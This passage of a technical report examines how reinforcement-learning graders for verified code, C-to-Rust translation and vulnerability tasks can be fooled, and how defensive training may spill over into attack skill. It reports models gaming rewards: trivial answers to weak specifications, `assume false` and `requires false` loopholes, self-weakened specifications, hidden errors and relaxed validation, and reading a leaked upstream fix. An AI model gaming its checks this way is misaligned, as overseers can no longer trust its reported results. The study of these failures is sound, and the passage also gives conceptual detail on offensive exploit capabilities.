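The first obligation arises even if the programmer writes no specification. Dafny would reject a version of `get_value` that reads `array[index]` without checking the index. A caller couldn't cause an out-of-bounds read by passing a false `len` either, because a Dafny array carries its own length.

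The solver often can't verify loops on its own. Without the second invariant, Dafny rejects `Largest` even though the code is correct. A model therefore has to write both the program and enough of the proof for the solver to finish it. A grader based on Dafny will reject some correct programs, but it should almost never accept one that violates the stated specification.

### Training on Dafny's verdicts

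Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 programming problems translated into Dafny. Each task gave a description, a specification and an empty method body. The model wrote eight completions per task, and the training used DAPO, the variant of GRPO that discards groups with uniform scores. The reward had three levels:

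- 1.0 if the program built, verified and passed the anti-cheating checks
- 0.1 if it built and passed those checks but did not verify
- 0 otherwise

The anti-cheating checks compared the preconditions and postconditions with the originals. They also rejected commands that switch off verification or make Dafny assume something false.

On 265 validation tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, then fell to 0.539 while the training reward reached 0.752. Tan attributes the gap to overfitting. The peak includes credit for programs that built but didn't verify, so between 53% and 58% of the programs verified, depending on how many only built.

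Tan warns that these rewards alone do not show better verification. The thesis examines five validation tasks that the training program logged at every checkpoint. Many of the verified answers were very short, and some did not solve the problem.

### A valid proof of a weak specification

One of the five tasks, Cowbell Packing, had a postcondition that required only `result >= 0`. The model wrote `result := 0;` and earned full reward. Dafny correctly verified this program, because zero satisfies the specification.

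A weak specification can also penalize real attempts to solve the problem. Suppose five of eight attempts just return zero, while three implement the real algorithm but leave out an invariant that Dafny needs. The first five score 1.0 and the other three score 0.1. Under GRPO, each attempt that returned zero gets an advantage of +0.77 and each of the others gets −1.29, so training would push the model away from solving the problem.

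In another task, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, a farm's remaining area, and the model wrote a program that called it. The program is correct, but rewarding it doesn't teach the model to find an algorithm. The task's designer could prevent this by declaring the helper `ghost`, which restricts it to specifications and proofs.

Both answers passed the anti-cheating checks because the model had left the specification alone. A model that can edit the specification has easier ways to pass verification. The precondition `requires false` forbids every call to the method, so any method body verifies. The command `assume false` makes Dafny accept a falsehood, from which every other statement follows. Models find such loopholes during training. *Re:Form* (2025) describes a model that wrote its own Dafny specifications and learned to make them so weak that they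 verified trivially. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports related behaviour on logic puzzles.

Some weak specifications look reasonable. The postcondition of `Largest` also allows a method that returns the largest number plus one, since nothing in the array exceeds that either. The specification needs a second promise, that the result is in the array:

```dafny
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
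```

### Checking the specification

Developers can test a specification by giving it wrong answers. For the array 3, 7, 5, the first postcondition of `Largest` rejects 5 but accepts 8, which the second postcondition rejects. A grader can repeat this with many wrong answers and score a specification by the share it rejects. *SpecRL* (2026) uses tests to reward models for more complete specifications. It gives zero reward for trivial conditions such as `ensures true`, for assumptions, and for changes to the program that the specification describes.

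Re:Form instead requires a specification at least as strong as a reference specification. This would catch the weak version of `Largest`, but somebody has to write a good reference first.

When the task supplies the specification, developers have to screen the tasks. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it revealed. Only 1,149 passed. Training the model on these was much harder, and its reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. This suggests that weak tasks had inflated the first result, although the new set also came from more sources and excluded easy problems.

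Another check is to write two formal versions of a task independently and look for contradictions. In *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), one agent turned a task's description into a Lean specification without seeing the tests, while another formalized the tests. Lean then checked whether any program could satisfy both. On SWE-bench tasks whose tests the researchers had altered to contradict the description, the system proved a conflict in up to 51.1% of cases. But the proofs apply only to the formal versions. When people compared 60 of these proofs with the original tasks, they judged 52 faithful.

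### Credit for part of a proof

A reward for full verification gives no learning signal when all eight attempts fail, which is common when a model has to write both the code and its proof. The credit Tan gives for code that builds helps a little, but a nearly finished proof gets the same credit as an empty method.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Prov­ably Correct Code*, instead give credit for each proof obligation that the program meets:

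credit = sum of (weight × share of obligations met) / sum of weights

The credit is a weighted average of the fraction of obligations met for each kind of obligation. When the model writes code, postconditions have a weight of 1 and preconditions of called methods have a weight of 0.5. A program that meets three of four postconditions and both preconditions gets a credit of (0.75 + 0.5) / 1.5, or 0.83. The researchers count the obligations before the attempt begins, so a model can't raise its credit by adding easy ones.

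Bonuses and penalties then keep dishonest attempts below honest ones:

| Attempt | Score |
|---|---:|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Specification changed | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Something assumed instead of proved | −2 or less |

The model has up to 20 turns to read Dafny's error messages and revise its program. A second model, trained only to write invariants and other annotations, also tries to complete each proof. The next table compares training methods for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on held-out programs from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny code.

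| Training | Verified when the model writes only the annotations | Verified when it writes code and annotations |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitation of reference solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Reward of 1 for full verification, otherwise 0 | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Credit for each obligation | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Partial credit made little difference when the model only had to annotate existing code, but it added 22.5 percentage points when the model also had to write the code. The researchers picked each model's best checkpoint using the same held-out programs they used for the final scores, so all the trained scores are somewhat inflated. Without this training, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 97.6% on the harder task and 95.4% on annotations alone, where its lead over the trained models was larger.

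These specifications came with the tasks. The audit compares them with the originals, so it cannot detect a specification that was too weak from the start. A second experiment shows another gap, between the proved program and the program people run. Its tasks come from SWE-Proof, which pairs real Python issues with small Python programs that capture the required behaviour. The model had to write and prove the small program and patch the real project.

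Training raised the share of proofs that verified from 76.1% to 88.1%, and the share of patches that passed the project's withheld tests from 59.6% to 72.5%. Before training, at least 16.5% of attempts paired a valid proof with a patch that failed. Some of those patches may have been correct, since SWE-bench tests sometimes reject valid solutions. But the proof does not cover the patch, so a grader still has to test it.

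### Repairing and dividing proofs

Tan also let a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, revise its program up to three times after reading Dafny's errors. Success on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each extra attempt reduced it by a quarter. The share of held-out tasks that the model verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis's abstract compares the 31.1% with 9.7%, but the 9.7% is the smaller model's average reward for a single attempt.

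The model mostly learned to write better first drafts. In the logged validation runs, 87 of 90 successes came on the first attempt. In training, more than half of the runs that failed on the first attempt ended up submitting empty or nearly empty code.

Recursive inference, the other method in the thesis, improves the search for a proof without further training. It uses Lean, in which the model often has to write out proof steps that Dafny's solver would find automatically. If a direct attempt fails, the model writes a sketch containing smaller claims and tries to prove each one separately, dividing hard claims further if needed. The system then combines the proofs, and Lean checks the complete proof.

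Tan tested this with GPT-5.3 Codex on 26 tasks that had defeated a simpler method. Ordinary generation with repeated repairs solved 12 of them at a reported cost of $19, and the full recursive system solved 18 at $133. Dividing the work was not enough by itself. An early recursive version solved only 11 tasks, while a version with shallow division and better repair solved 14.

The method did not carry over to proofs about curve25519-dalek, a real cryptographic library. The recursive system had solved 2 of 30 tasks in an unfinished run, while direct generation with Lean tools solved 5.

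Success rates vary widely between proof languages. Tan cites a benchmark on which models without further training verified 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Newer models do better in Lean. On VERINA, a set of Lean programming tasks, OpenAI's o3 completed only 4.9% of the proofs in an earlier evaluation. In Tan's evaluation, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 117 of 187 tasks (62.6%) after repeated repairs to its attempts. The two evaluations used different procedures, so the increase is only approximate.

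Some of the skill transfers between languages. After Ma and colleagues trained a model only on Dafny, its score on a set of Verus tasks rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

### Translating C into Rust

Rewriting old C code in Rust can remove memory errors without a proof of what the program does. In ordinary Rust, a call to `get_value` with index 10 would stop the program instead of returning whatever is in memory past the end of the list. An attacker might still crash the program, but could not use this call to read secrets.

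The compiler's guarantee doesn't cover code marked `unsafe`, which may use memory in ways the compiler can't check. A translator could therefore mark everything `unsafe` and still produce a program that compiles, so a grader has to measure how much unsafe code remains and test whether the new program behaves like the old one.

DARPA's TRACTOR programme funds research on automatic translation from C to Rust. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the results. A modified compiler counts the operations that require `unsafe`, but the count doesn't show whether they were necessary. For example, a library that other C programs will call needs some unsafe code at its boundary. One team produced a safe function inside such a boundary, but the unsafe code around it performed the whole computation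 and never called the safe function.

The evaluators compare behaviour by running both programs on the same inputs and checking the output, error messages, exit code and changes to files. They keep some of the programs hidden from the teams. Okhravi and colleagues stress that this comparison tests equivalence but does not prove it.

Matching the original program's behaviour is a doubtful goal when the original has flaws. The evaluators generally expect a translation to do what the compiled C program does, even when the C language leaves the result undefined, so a faithful translation of `get_value` would keep the out-of-bounds read. They leave known cases like this out of the automatic score and assess them separately. They consider a silent change in behaviour the most dangerous outcome, but say the best way to handle such flaws is unclear.

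The public benchmark began with 150 C programs. According to *ORBIT* (2026), which presents a translation system, the evaluation report combined the teams' results on these programs, so outsiders cannot compare teams program by program.

There is more detail on how often translators' own checks fail. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, retested the published output of 11 systems. All 11 had released faulty translations, with 160 defects in total. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations, and for 81 of these, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that exposed the fault. Some of the faults were plain errors:

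- The command `tail -c 3` should print the last three bytes of a file, but the translated version printed the last three lines.
- A function that should append a given number of characters ignored the number and appended the whole text.
- A function that should return n(2n − 1) returned n². For n = 3, the C program gives 15 and the Rust version gives 9.

The n² function had passed a model checker, a tool that examines every input within set limits. The test's setup kept execution from reaching the line that compared the two programs. Even a working comparison would have missed the fault, because the checker tried only 0 and 1, and the two formulas agree on both.

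Hassnain counted only differences on inputs for which the C program's behaviour is defined. A language model helped sort the differences into defects, and a person checked a sample of 12, so the exact total is uncertain. It is probably too low. Hassnain measured the new tests by planting small bugs in translations that had behaved correctly. The tests caught 91% of these bugs for one system but only 20% for another.

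Planting bugs also takes little work as a way to estimate a grader's false-accept rate before training. Of the 34 translators Hassnain surveyed, only one had a check that had been tested on translations known to be wrong. The estimate would still be rough, because a trained model may make mistakes that differ from the planted bugs. Researchers already use reinforcement learning for translation, as in *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and a check that never compares the translation with the original would not reward a model for preserving the original's behaviour.

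### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the properties in the specification. A verified web application can still show one user's messages to another if the specification does not state who may read them. Someone has to supply that rule, as with the privacy flaws in LSCBench.

Proofs also depend on code that Dafny doesn't verify. When a Dafny program calls an ordinary library, the programmer describes what the library does, and the verifier accepts the description without checking it. If somebody had wrongly described the unsafe settings loader in the LSCBench example as harmless, the verifier would still have accepted a proof about the surrounding code. Dafny also translates verified programs into languages such as Java or Python, so users have to trust the translation and the system that runs the translated code.

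Code with a checked proof can also leak information through side channels, such as timing or power use. Suppose a function compares a password with a guess one character at a time and stops at the first difference. It takes slightly longer to reject a guess with more correct characters at the start, so an attacker who measures the time may be able to work out the password piece by piece. A proven postcondition about the returned value can guarantee the right answer for every guess, but it does not rule out this leak.

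The main obstacle to verifying existing software is the amount of work it takes. Tan reports that published projects often contain three to ten lines of proof for each line of code, and that large ones can take experts years. Specifications also get longer when they have to describe real projects. The median specification is 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof, even though each SWE-Proof specification covers only the behaviour relevant to one issue. Tan writes that, in practice, formal verification protects a narrow set of critical components, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptography, while most of the software around them ships without proofs.

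## MiMo-V2.6 and the large supply of attack tasks

Most of the defensive graders described so far need people to supply something for each task, such as an audited fix, a set of tests or a specification. A task in which the model triggers a known flaw needs none of these. *MiMo-V2.6* explains how Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, chose and graded such tasks when it trained its MiMo-V2.6 language models with reinforcement learning.

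### Triggering a described flaw

Each task describes a flaw in a real project, and the model has to produce an input that triggers it. The model receives the full source code and a compiled program, so it can test inputs and examine the program's memory as it runs. Xiaomi's researchers call triggering flaws a foundational offensive skill because exploit development builds on it.

The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has run fuzzers on open-source projects since 2016. Xiaomi chose it because it supplies tens of thousands of confirmed flaws, more than any other source of security tasks. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2024) reports a lower count of 10,440 records, so Xiaomi's figure may cover a wider range of crashes. It also reports errors in 14.5% of the records, for example in the crash or the fix.

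A large C or C++ program can have dozens of crashes within reach, so the grader has to tell the described flaw from the others. It compares two details of the sanitizer's report with the original report from OSS-Fuzz:

- the type of flaw, such as an out-of-bounds read
- the crash location, which is the topmost function on the crash stack that belongs to the project itself

Suppose the task describes an out-of-bounds read in `get_value`. An input passes if it makes `get_value` read outside the list, whether the index is 10 or −1. Crashing the program's image decoder doesn't count, even though that crash is real.

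The comparison only matches text, so it takes almost no compute and always produces the same result for the same report. Xiaomi also writes each task description from the original report, so the description tells the model exactly which crash the grader checks for.

CyberGym, a benchmark for the same kind of task, instead runs the input on both the flawed program and the fixed one, and accepts it if only the flawed program crashes. Xiaomi's researchers object that this check rejects a correct input whenever the fix is incomplete, because both programs then crash. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also change the result.

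Xiaomi's check cannot distinguish between two flaws of the same type that crash in the same function. This hardly matters for an attack task, since the model has still caused the crash it was asked for. But if a developer reversed the check to grade patches, the grader would accept a patch that only moved the crash to another function, because the crash would no longer match the original report.

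### Gains on attack benchmarks

Security tasks made up 4% of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning tasks. Each training round used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each. If the 4% share held in every round, the model made about 1,000 attempts at 63 security tasks per round. Over the 30 rounds that Xiaomi charts, this comes to about 1,900 tasks, not counting those that the training program discarded because every attempt passed or every one failed. The run therefore probably used only a fraction of the flaws in OSS-Fuzz.

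The next table compares the larger model with its predecessor on five security benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it measures | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CyberGym | Triggering known flaws | 40.0 | 94.0 |
| MiMo Cyber Bench | Xiaomi's internal security evaluation | 0.0 | 80.2 |
| SEC Bench Pro | Triggering complex flaws from bug reports | 17.7 | 66.3 |
| ExploitBench | Progress through the stages of an exploit | 16.6 | 47.9 |
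| ExploitGym | Developing an exploit from a flaw | 0.2 | 17.8 |

None of the five benchmarks measures patching. The gains were largest on those closest to the training task, and the model still rarely succeeded on ExploitGym.

Reinforcement learning on security tasks does not account for all of these gains. Xiaomi also changed earlier stages of training, and afterwards trained the model to imitate several specialized models. Xiaomi corrected CyberGym's test environments with its own method, so its scores may not be comparable with those from other developers. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's score of 0.0 on the internal benchmark is also hard to reconcile with its 40.0 on CyberGym.

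Xiaomi's experiment with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, isolates the effect better. The model scored 5.7 on a smaller version of the internal benchmark. After learning to imitate MiMo's work in several fields, including security, it scored 31.3. Reinforcement learning on security tasks alone then raised the score to 47.0. The test tasks were of the same kind as the training tasks, so this result doesn't show whether the model also became better at patching. Xiaomi has released about 1,000 of the security training tasks.

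Alibaba's *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes training that rewards one model for a working exploit and another for a patch that blocks the attack and keeps the program working. But Alibaba's researchers tested the resulting model on 15 security benchmarks of multiple-choice questions and short analysis tasks, such as predicting how severe a flaw is. None of them requires a patch, so the training's effect on patching is unknown.

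### Why a crash alone is a poor reward

A simpler grader would reward any crash. In a conference talk, *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, Brumley (2026) argues that rewarding any crash teaches a model to find the easiest flaw in a program again and again. Brumley is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and an officer of Bugcrowd, a security company that sells training environments.

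Xiaomi prevents this repetition by naming the flaw. Brumley objects that telling the model which function contains the flaw removes much of the search, because the relevant code may then be short enough to read at once. If he is right, Xiaomi's tasks train a model more to reach a known flaw than to discover a new one.

Brumley proposes asking the model to audit the whole program without telling it how many flaws to expect. The model can submit several inputs. The grader runs them all, groups the crashes by their stacks to identify distinct flaws, and adds any new flaw to its list. It then scores recall, the share of listed flaws that the model found, and precision, the share of submissions that demonstrate a real flaw. Brumley describes multiplying the two but gives no complete formula.

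Suppose a program has four flaws. One attempt submits four inputs that all trigger the same easy flaw. A second submits three inputs that trigger different flaws and one that causes no crash. If every crash earns a point, the first attempt wins 4 to 3. Under Brumley's method, the first attempt has 25% recall and, if duplicates count as valid, 100% precision, for a score of 0.25. The second has 75% recall and 75% precision, for a score of 0.56.

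The grader's list of flaws will often be incomplete. Brumley reports that half of the hand-built programs in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, an earlier contest his team won, contained flaws unknown to the organizers. An attack grader can add such a flaw to its list once a model submits an input that triggers it. Grouping crashes by stack trace is less reliable, since one flaw can crash a program in several places and earn the model credit more than once.

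Exploit tasks also have intermediate stages that a grader can observe. ExploitBench, which Brumley helped develop, scores 16 capabilities, from triggering a flaw to running code of the attacker's choice. Brumley reports results for 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Gemini and Kimi triggered about half of the flaws but never reached the final stage. A reward for the final stage alone would have given them nothing to learn from, while partial credit would have rewarded their progress. Partial credit for a patch is riskier, because a patch can stop a crash without getting any closer to a proper fix.

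### Competition challenges and commercial environments

Security competitions are another source of attack tasks. In a capture-the-flag contest, players solve a security problem to recover a hidden piece of text called a flag. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents environments built from 658 archived challenges. The challenge categories are cryptography, exploiting compiled programs, analyzing compiled programs, web security, forensics and miscellaneous problems, with none for patching.

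The grader only has to compare the submitted flag with the correct one. A model is very unlikely to guess a flag, so a false accept usually means the flag leaked. For some challenges, the environment generates a new flag for every attempt, which stops a model from reusing an old one.

Zhuo and colleagues had a language model write the configuration files for each challenge. This took half a second on average, compared with up to an hour for an expert. Of the 658 environments, 650 started correctly in all three separate runs. A challenge that starts correctly may still be unsolvable, and the two models that generated the training data solved only 274.

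Zhuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate 486 successful attempts, with at most two per challenge, instead of using reinforcement learning. The model's average success rate on 323 challenges from three benchmarks rose from 22.0% to 31.9%. About half of the additional successes were on challenges for high-school students, where the rate rose from 65.9% to 83.5%. On university-level challenges, it rose from 4.7% to 10.4%.

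Companies also sell environments to AI developers. In May 2026, Bugcrowd (2026) announced a product in which models find, exploit and fix flaws in open-source software. The company claims to offer "hundreds of thousands of training environments" and says leading model developers already use them. It does not say how many involve patching. Brumley says the company supplies some customers with up to 10,000 environments a month.

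These are the seller's own figures, and a single flaw could supply several environments, such as one for finding it, another for exploiting it and a third for fixing it. Brumley also says the company's system searches open-source software for new flaws, so its supply does not depend only on public records.

### Turning an attack task into a patching task

The same OSS-Fuzz record can supply both attack and patching tasks, but patching tasks require more preparation. The table is based on a grader like PatchBench's, which compares each patch with a repaired program.

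| Item | Triggering the flaw | Patching the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Working build | One build of the flawed program | A new build for every attempt |
| Proofs of vulnerability | One, to confirm the flaw and provide the expected report | Several that reach the flaw by different routes |
| Behaviour tests | None | Unit tests and harmless inputs |
| Reference fix | None | One that somebody has audited |

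Old software is difficult to build for either task. When Mei and colleagues tried existing tools, 63% of the old versions failed to build, often because the libraries they needed had changed. Their system, ARVO, rebuilt the program and reproduced the crash for 81% of the flaws they attempted, or 6,138 flaws in 311 projects. It can also recompile a program after someone changes the code, which a patching task requires.

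ARVO supplies one crashing input per flaw, and a fuzzer can produce more with little computation. At PatchBench's 20 minutes per flaw, fuzzing all 6,138 would take about 2,000 hours of machine time. The fuzzer also produces harmless inputs, but the environment's developers have to add code to record the program's output on them.

Unit tests take more work because the developers have to get each project's test suite running and confirm that its results are stable. Xiaomi's procedure for ordinary coding tasks gives an idea of the effort:

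1. Some tests must fail before the reference fix and pass after it, while others must pass both times.
2. The results must stay the same over eight runs.
3. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and another agent looks for correct work that the tests rejected and wrong work that they accepted.

When Xiaomi trained a model on coding tasks with tests alone as the grader, the model increasingly hid errors and relaxed input validation to pass. In security work, relaxed validation can itself be a vulnerability. Xiaomi added a grader that compares the passing patches for each task and gives more credit to the better ones. All grading accounted for 12.7% of the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger model.

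ARVO automatically identifies the developers' change to use as the reference fix, and it is right 89.4% of the time. If that rate holds throughout the collection, about 650 of the 6,138 flaws have the wrong fix attached. A wrong fix could silently disable a security check like PatchBench's. If it leaves the flaw in place, the original input crashes both the flawed program and the supposedly repaired one, so the grader discards that input and may never test the patch being graded against the flaw.

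A published fix can also leak into the task. Xiaomi found that an agent repairing the Python testing tool pytest installed a newer release and read the corrected code. Xiaomi cut off the network, as Le and colleagues recommend, and had another agent search for remaining leaks until it found none. Attack tasks built from ARVO need similar precautions, because the collection is public and includes the crashing inputs.

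### Comparing the supply

Public collections give a rough idea of how many tasks of each kind are available.

| Collection | Tasks or flaws | What is ready to use |
|---|---:|---|
| ARVO | 6,138 | A build and a crashing input, enough for an attack task |
| ARVO flaws with the right fix identified | about 5,500 (estimate) | The above and an unaudited fix |
| Xiaomi's released security tasks | about 1,000 | Attack tasks with a grader |
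| CTF-Dojo | 658 | Competition challenges with a flag check |
| PatchBench | 213 | Patching tasks with tests and an audited fix |
| Le and colleagues' collection | 112 | Patching tasks with maintainers' tests |

PatchBench draws its flaws from ARVO. For every task in PatchBench, ARVO has about 29 flaws ready to use in attack tasks. This ratio overstates how hard it is to turn flaws into patching tasks, because PatchBench deliberately left out flaws that developers had fixed close to where the program crashed, and many of those could probably become patching tasks too. Bugcrowd's figures can't be used to refine the estimate without a breakdown by type of task.

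Newly discovered flaws may widen the gap. They make good attack tasks because a model cannot have memorized them, and Brumley describes using them for this reason. But the software's developers have not yet written a fix or a test for it. To turn such a flaw into a patching task, somebody would first have to write and audit a fix, or the environment would need a grader that works without one, such as an attacker that tries to bypass each patch.

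## Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and the spillover from defence to attack

Training a model to remove flaws also teaches it how programs fail, which an attacker can use. Offensive spillover is a model's gain in attacking skill from defensive training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developing AI for defence may also speed up the development of attacking skill. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described how they deal with this problem, but neither has published a measurement of the spillover.

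### The skills Anthropic chose for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how a small research team prepared Claude Sonnet 4.5 for security work. The team focused on finding flaws in code, patching them, and testing simulated computer systems for weaknesses. It avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying that basic penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) also helps defenders.

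Most of the results that Anthropic published measure skills an attacker could use:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Earlier model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cybench (competition challenges), ten attempts | 76.5% | 35.9% (Sonnet 3.7) |
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws), at most $2 per flaw | 28.9% | no figure given |
| CyberGym, 30 attempts | 66.7% | no figure given |
| Finding new flaws in CyberGym's projects, one attempt | 5% | about 2% (Sonnet 4) |
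| Finding new flaws, 30 attempts | over 33% | no figure given |
| Patches judged equivalent to the developers' fix | 15% | no figure given |

The patching result is preliminary. Claude graded its own patches against the developers' versions, and Anthropic acknowledges that this method rejects valid alternatives. There is also no figure for an earlier model, so the result can't show whether the team's work improved patching.

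As a rough independent estimate, Le and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 passed the maintainers' tests on five more of their 112 bugs than Sonnet 4.0 did. The two models differ in much more than their security training, so neither this gain nor the rise in flaw-finding can be credited to that training alone.

### What Anthropic says about Claude Mythos Preview

Six months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was much better at attacking software than its predecessors. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic did not explicitly train it for this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which they say also made the model better at patching.

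A month earlier, Anthropic had described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. When its researchers asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a rerun of the experiment.

Another test covered about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of what the program does next). Opus 4.6's highest grade was 3, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten fully patched targets.

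Carlini and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without knowing what the training contained. Their wording also doesn't rule out that training on finding and patching flaws, like Sonnet 4.5's, contributed to the skill. If it did, some of the gain would be spillover from defensive training, and the rest would come from making the model more capable in general.

### Independent tests and OpenAI's classifications

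The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found that Mythos Preview was more capable than earlier models. In controlled tests, it carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when the testers told it to and gave it network access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level security tasks.

OpenAI classifies its models by their skill at cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework, which has High and Critical levels for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) places GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with extra security training, at High. The same month, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed a later model, Astra, after it showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI formally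 placed Astra at Critical in September and began a limited release.

These tests and levels show how dangerous a model could be, but not where its skill came from. There are no equivalent tests or levels for defence, so a model can move up a level without anyone knowing how much its patching has improved.

### Which skills patching and exploiting share

A flaw that Mythos Preview found in the video software FFmpeg shows where defence and attack overlap. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into numbered slices. A table records which slice each part of the frame belongs to, with 65,535 marking parts not yet assigned to a slice. Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536, so that one slice gets the number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats a part that doesn't exist as a neighbour in the same slice, and writes outside its memory.

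Both an attacker and a defender have to read the code and notice that a real slice can have the same number as the marker. Both also benefit from building a frame where this happens, the attacker to trigger the flaw and the defender to test a patch.

After that, the defender has to correct the numbering without breaking legitimate videos, while the attacker has to turn a write of a few bytes into control of the program. Carlini and colleagues think the attacker's task would be difficult for this flaw.

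| Skill | Use in patching | Use in exploiting |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Needed | Needed |
| Locating the cause | Needed | Usually needed |
| Reproducing the flaw | Needed unless someone supplies a proof | Needed |
| Preserving behaviour | Needed for all legitimate inputs | Needed only to keep the program running during the attack |
| Building an exploit | Not needed | Needed |

A published fix can help an attacker with the first two skills. Mythos Preview wrote some of its exploits given only a flaw's public identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed it.

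The overlap suggests that the design of a patching environment, including its grader, affects spillover. If the environment supplies the proof of vulnerability, the model has less need to practise reproducing flaws. Almost all of Codex's patches on PatchBench stopped the original proof, so only the stricter checks, on whether a patch fixed the cause of the flaw and preserved the program's behaviour, separated good patches from bad ones. Rewarding patches that pass those checks would direct more of the training towards preserving behaviour, which is of little use to an attacker. No published work has tested either idea.

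### Defining a spillover ratio

A simple way to express spillover is to divide the attack gain by the defence gain:

spillover ratio = gain in attack score / gain in defence score

Suppose training on patches raises a model's share of correct patches from 30% to 50% and its share of working exploits from 10% to 16%. The attack gain is 6 percentage points and the defence gain is 20, so the ratio is 0.3. A ratio of zero would mean no measured spillover, and a negative ratio would mean the model got worse at attacking as it improved at defence.

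The ratio depends on the patch grader. If 50% of patches merely stopped the crash before the same training and 80% did afterwards, a single-proof grader would show a defence gain of 30 points and a ratio of 0.2. The training would look safer only because the grader accepted wrong patches. Such a grader can also make training look less safe, because a model that already passes 97% of the tasks can gain at most three points, however much its patches improve.

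The two scores also measure different things. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that attack and defence need not share a performance scale, and that the outcome depends on how the two kinds of skill interact. One more working exploit may do much more or much less harm than one more correct patch prevents. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't show that training favours defenders. The ratio is most useful for comparing training methods on the same pair of tests, and researchers should report both gains alongside it.

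The ratio may also rise as models improve. Suppose an exploit requires five steps and a patch requires two, and the model has the same probability of completing each step. The next table shows the effect of raising that probability by 30 percentage points from different starting levels.

| Success at each step | Gain in patches | Gain in exploits | Spillover ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% → 60% | 27 points | 7.5 points | 0.28 |
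| 60% → 90% | 45 points | 51 points | 1.14 |

Real tasks are less regular, but the calculation shows how a steady improvement in shared skills could produce a sudden gain in exploits like the one between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A low ratio for a small model might be a poor guide to the ratio for a large one.

### The experiment that would measure spillover

To measure spillover properly, researchers could train three copies of one base model for the same amount of time, one on patching, one on exploitation and one on ordinary coding. They would then test all three copies and the untrained model on all three kinds of task. The invented results below are gains over the untrained model, in percentage points.

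| Training | Correct patches | Working exploits | Ordinary coding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patching | +20 | +6 | +4 |
| Exploitation | +8 | +24 | +2 |
| Ordinary coding | +10 | +5 | +12 |

The first row gives the ratio of 0.3 from the earlier example. But training on ordinary coding also added 5 points to the exploit score, so most of that row's attack gain may come from better programming. Compared with ordinary coding, training on patches added 10 points in defence and only 1 in attack. If these were real results, avoiding patch training would do little to limit attacking skill as long as the developer kept improving the model's coding.

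In the other direction, shown in the second row, training on exploitation improved patching by 8 points, less than training on ordinary coding did. A developer with this result would have little reason to teach a model to attack just to improve its patching.

A fair comparison would need several precautions:

- The patching and exploitation tasks should use the same flaws, so that a difference in software does not look like a difference in skill. The tests should use other projects.
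- The attack tests should score triggering a flaw and building an exploit separately, because patching shares the first skill but not the second.
- The researchers should measure refusals separately from skill. A model that refuses to write an exploit may still know how.
- They should repeat each training run and use many test tasks. With 1,000 independent tasks, the difference between the exploit scores of two models has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The one-point difference in the example would be too small to detect.

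### The nearest published results

No published study appears to have run this three-way comparison. Several have done parts of it.

In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained models on repairs. They had language models insert flaws into working C and C++ projects. They kept a flaw only if the project's tests still passed and an input triggered it in the altered program but not in the original. Of 16,172 attempts, 1,034 met these conditions. The original code serves as a fix for each inserted flaw, which newly discovered flaws lack.
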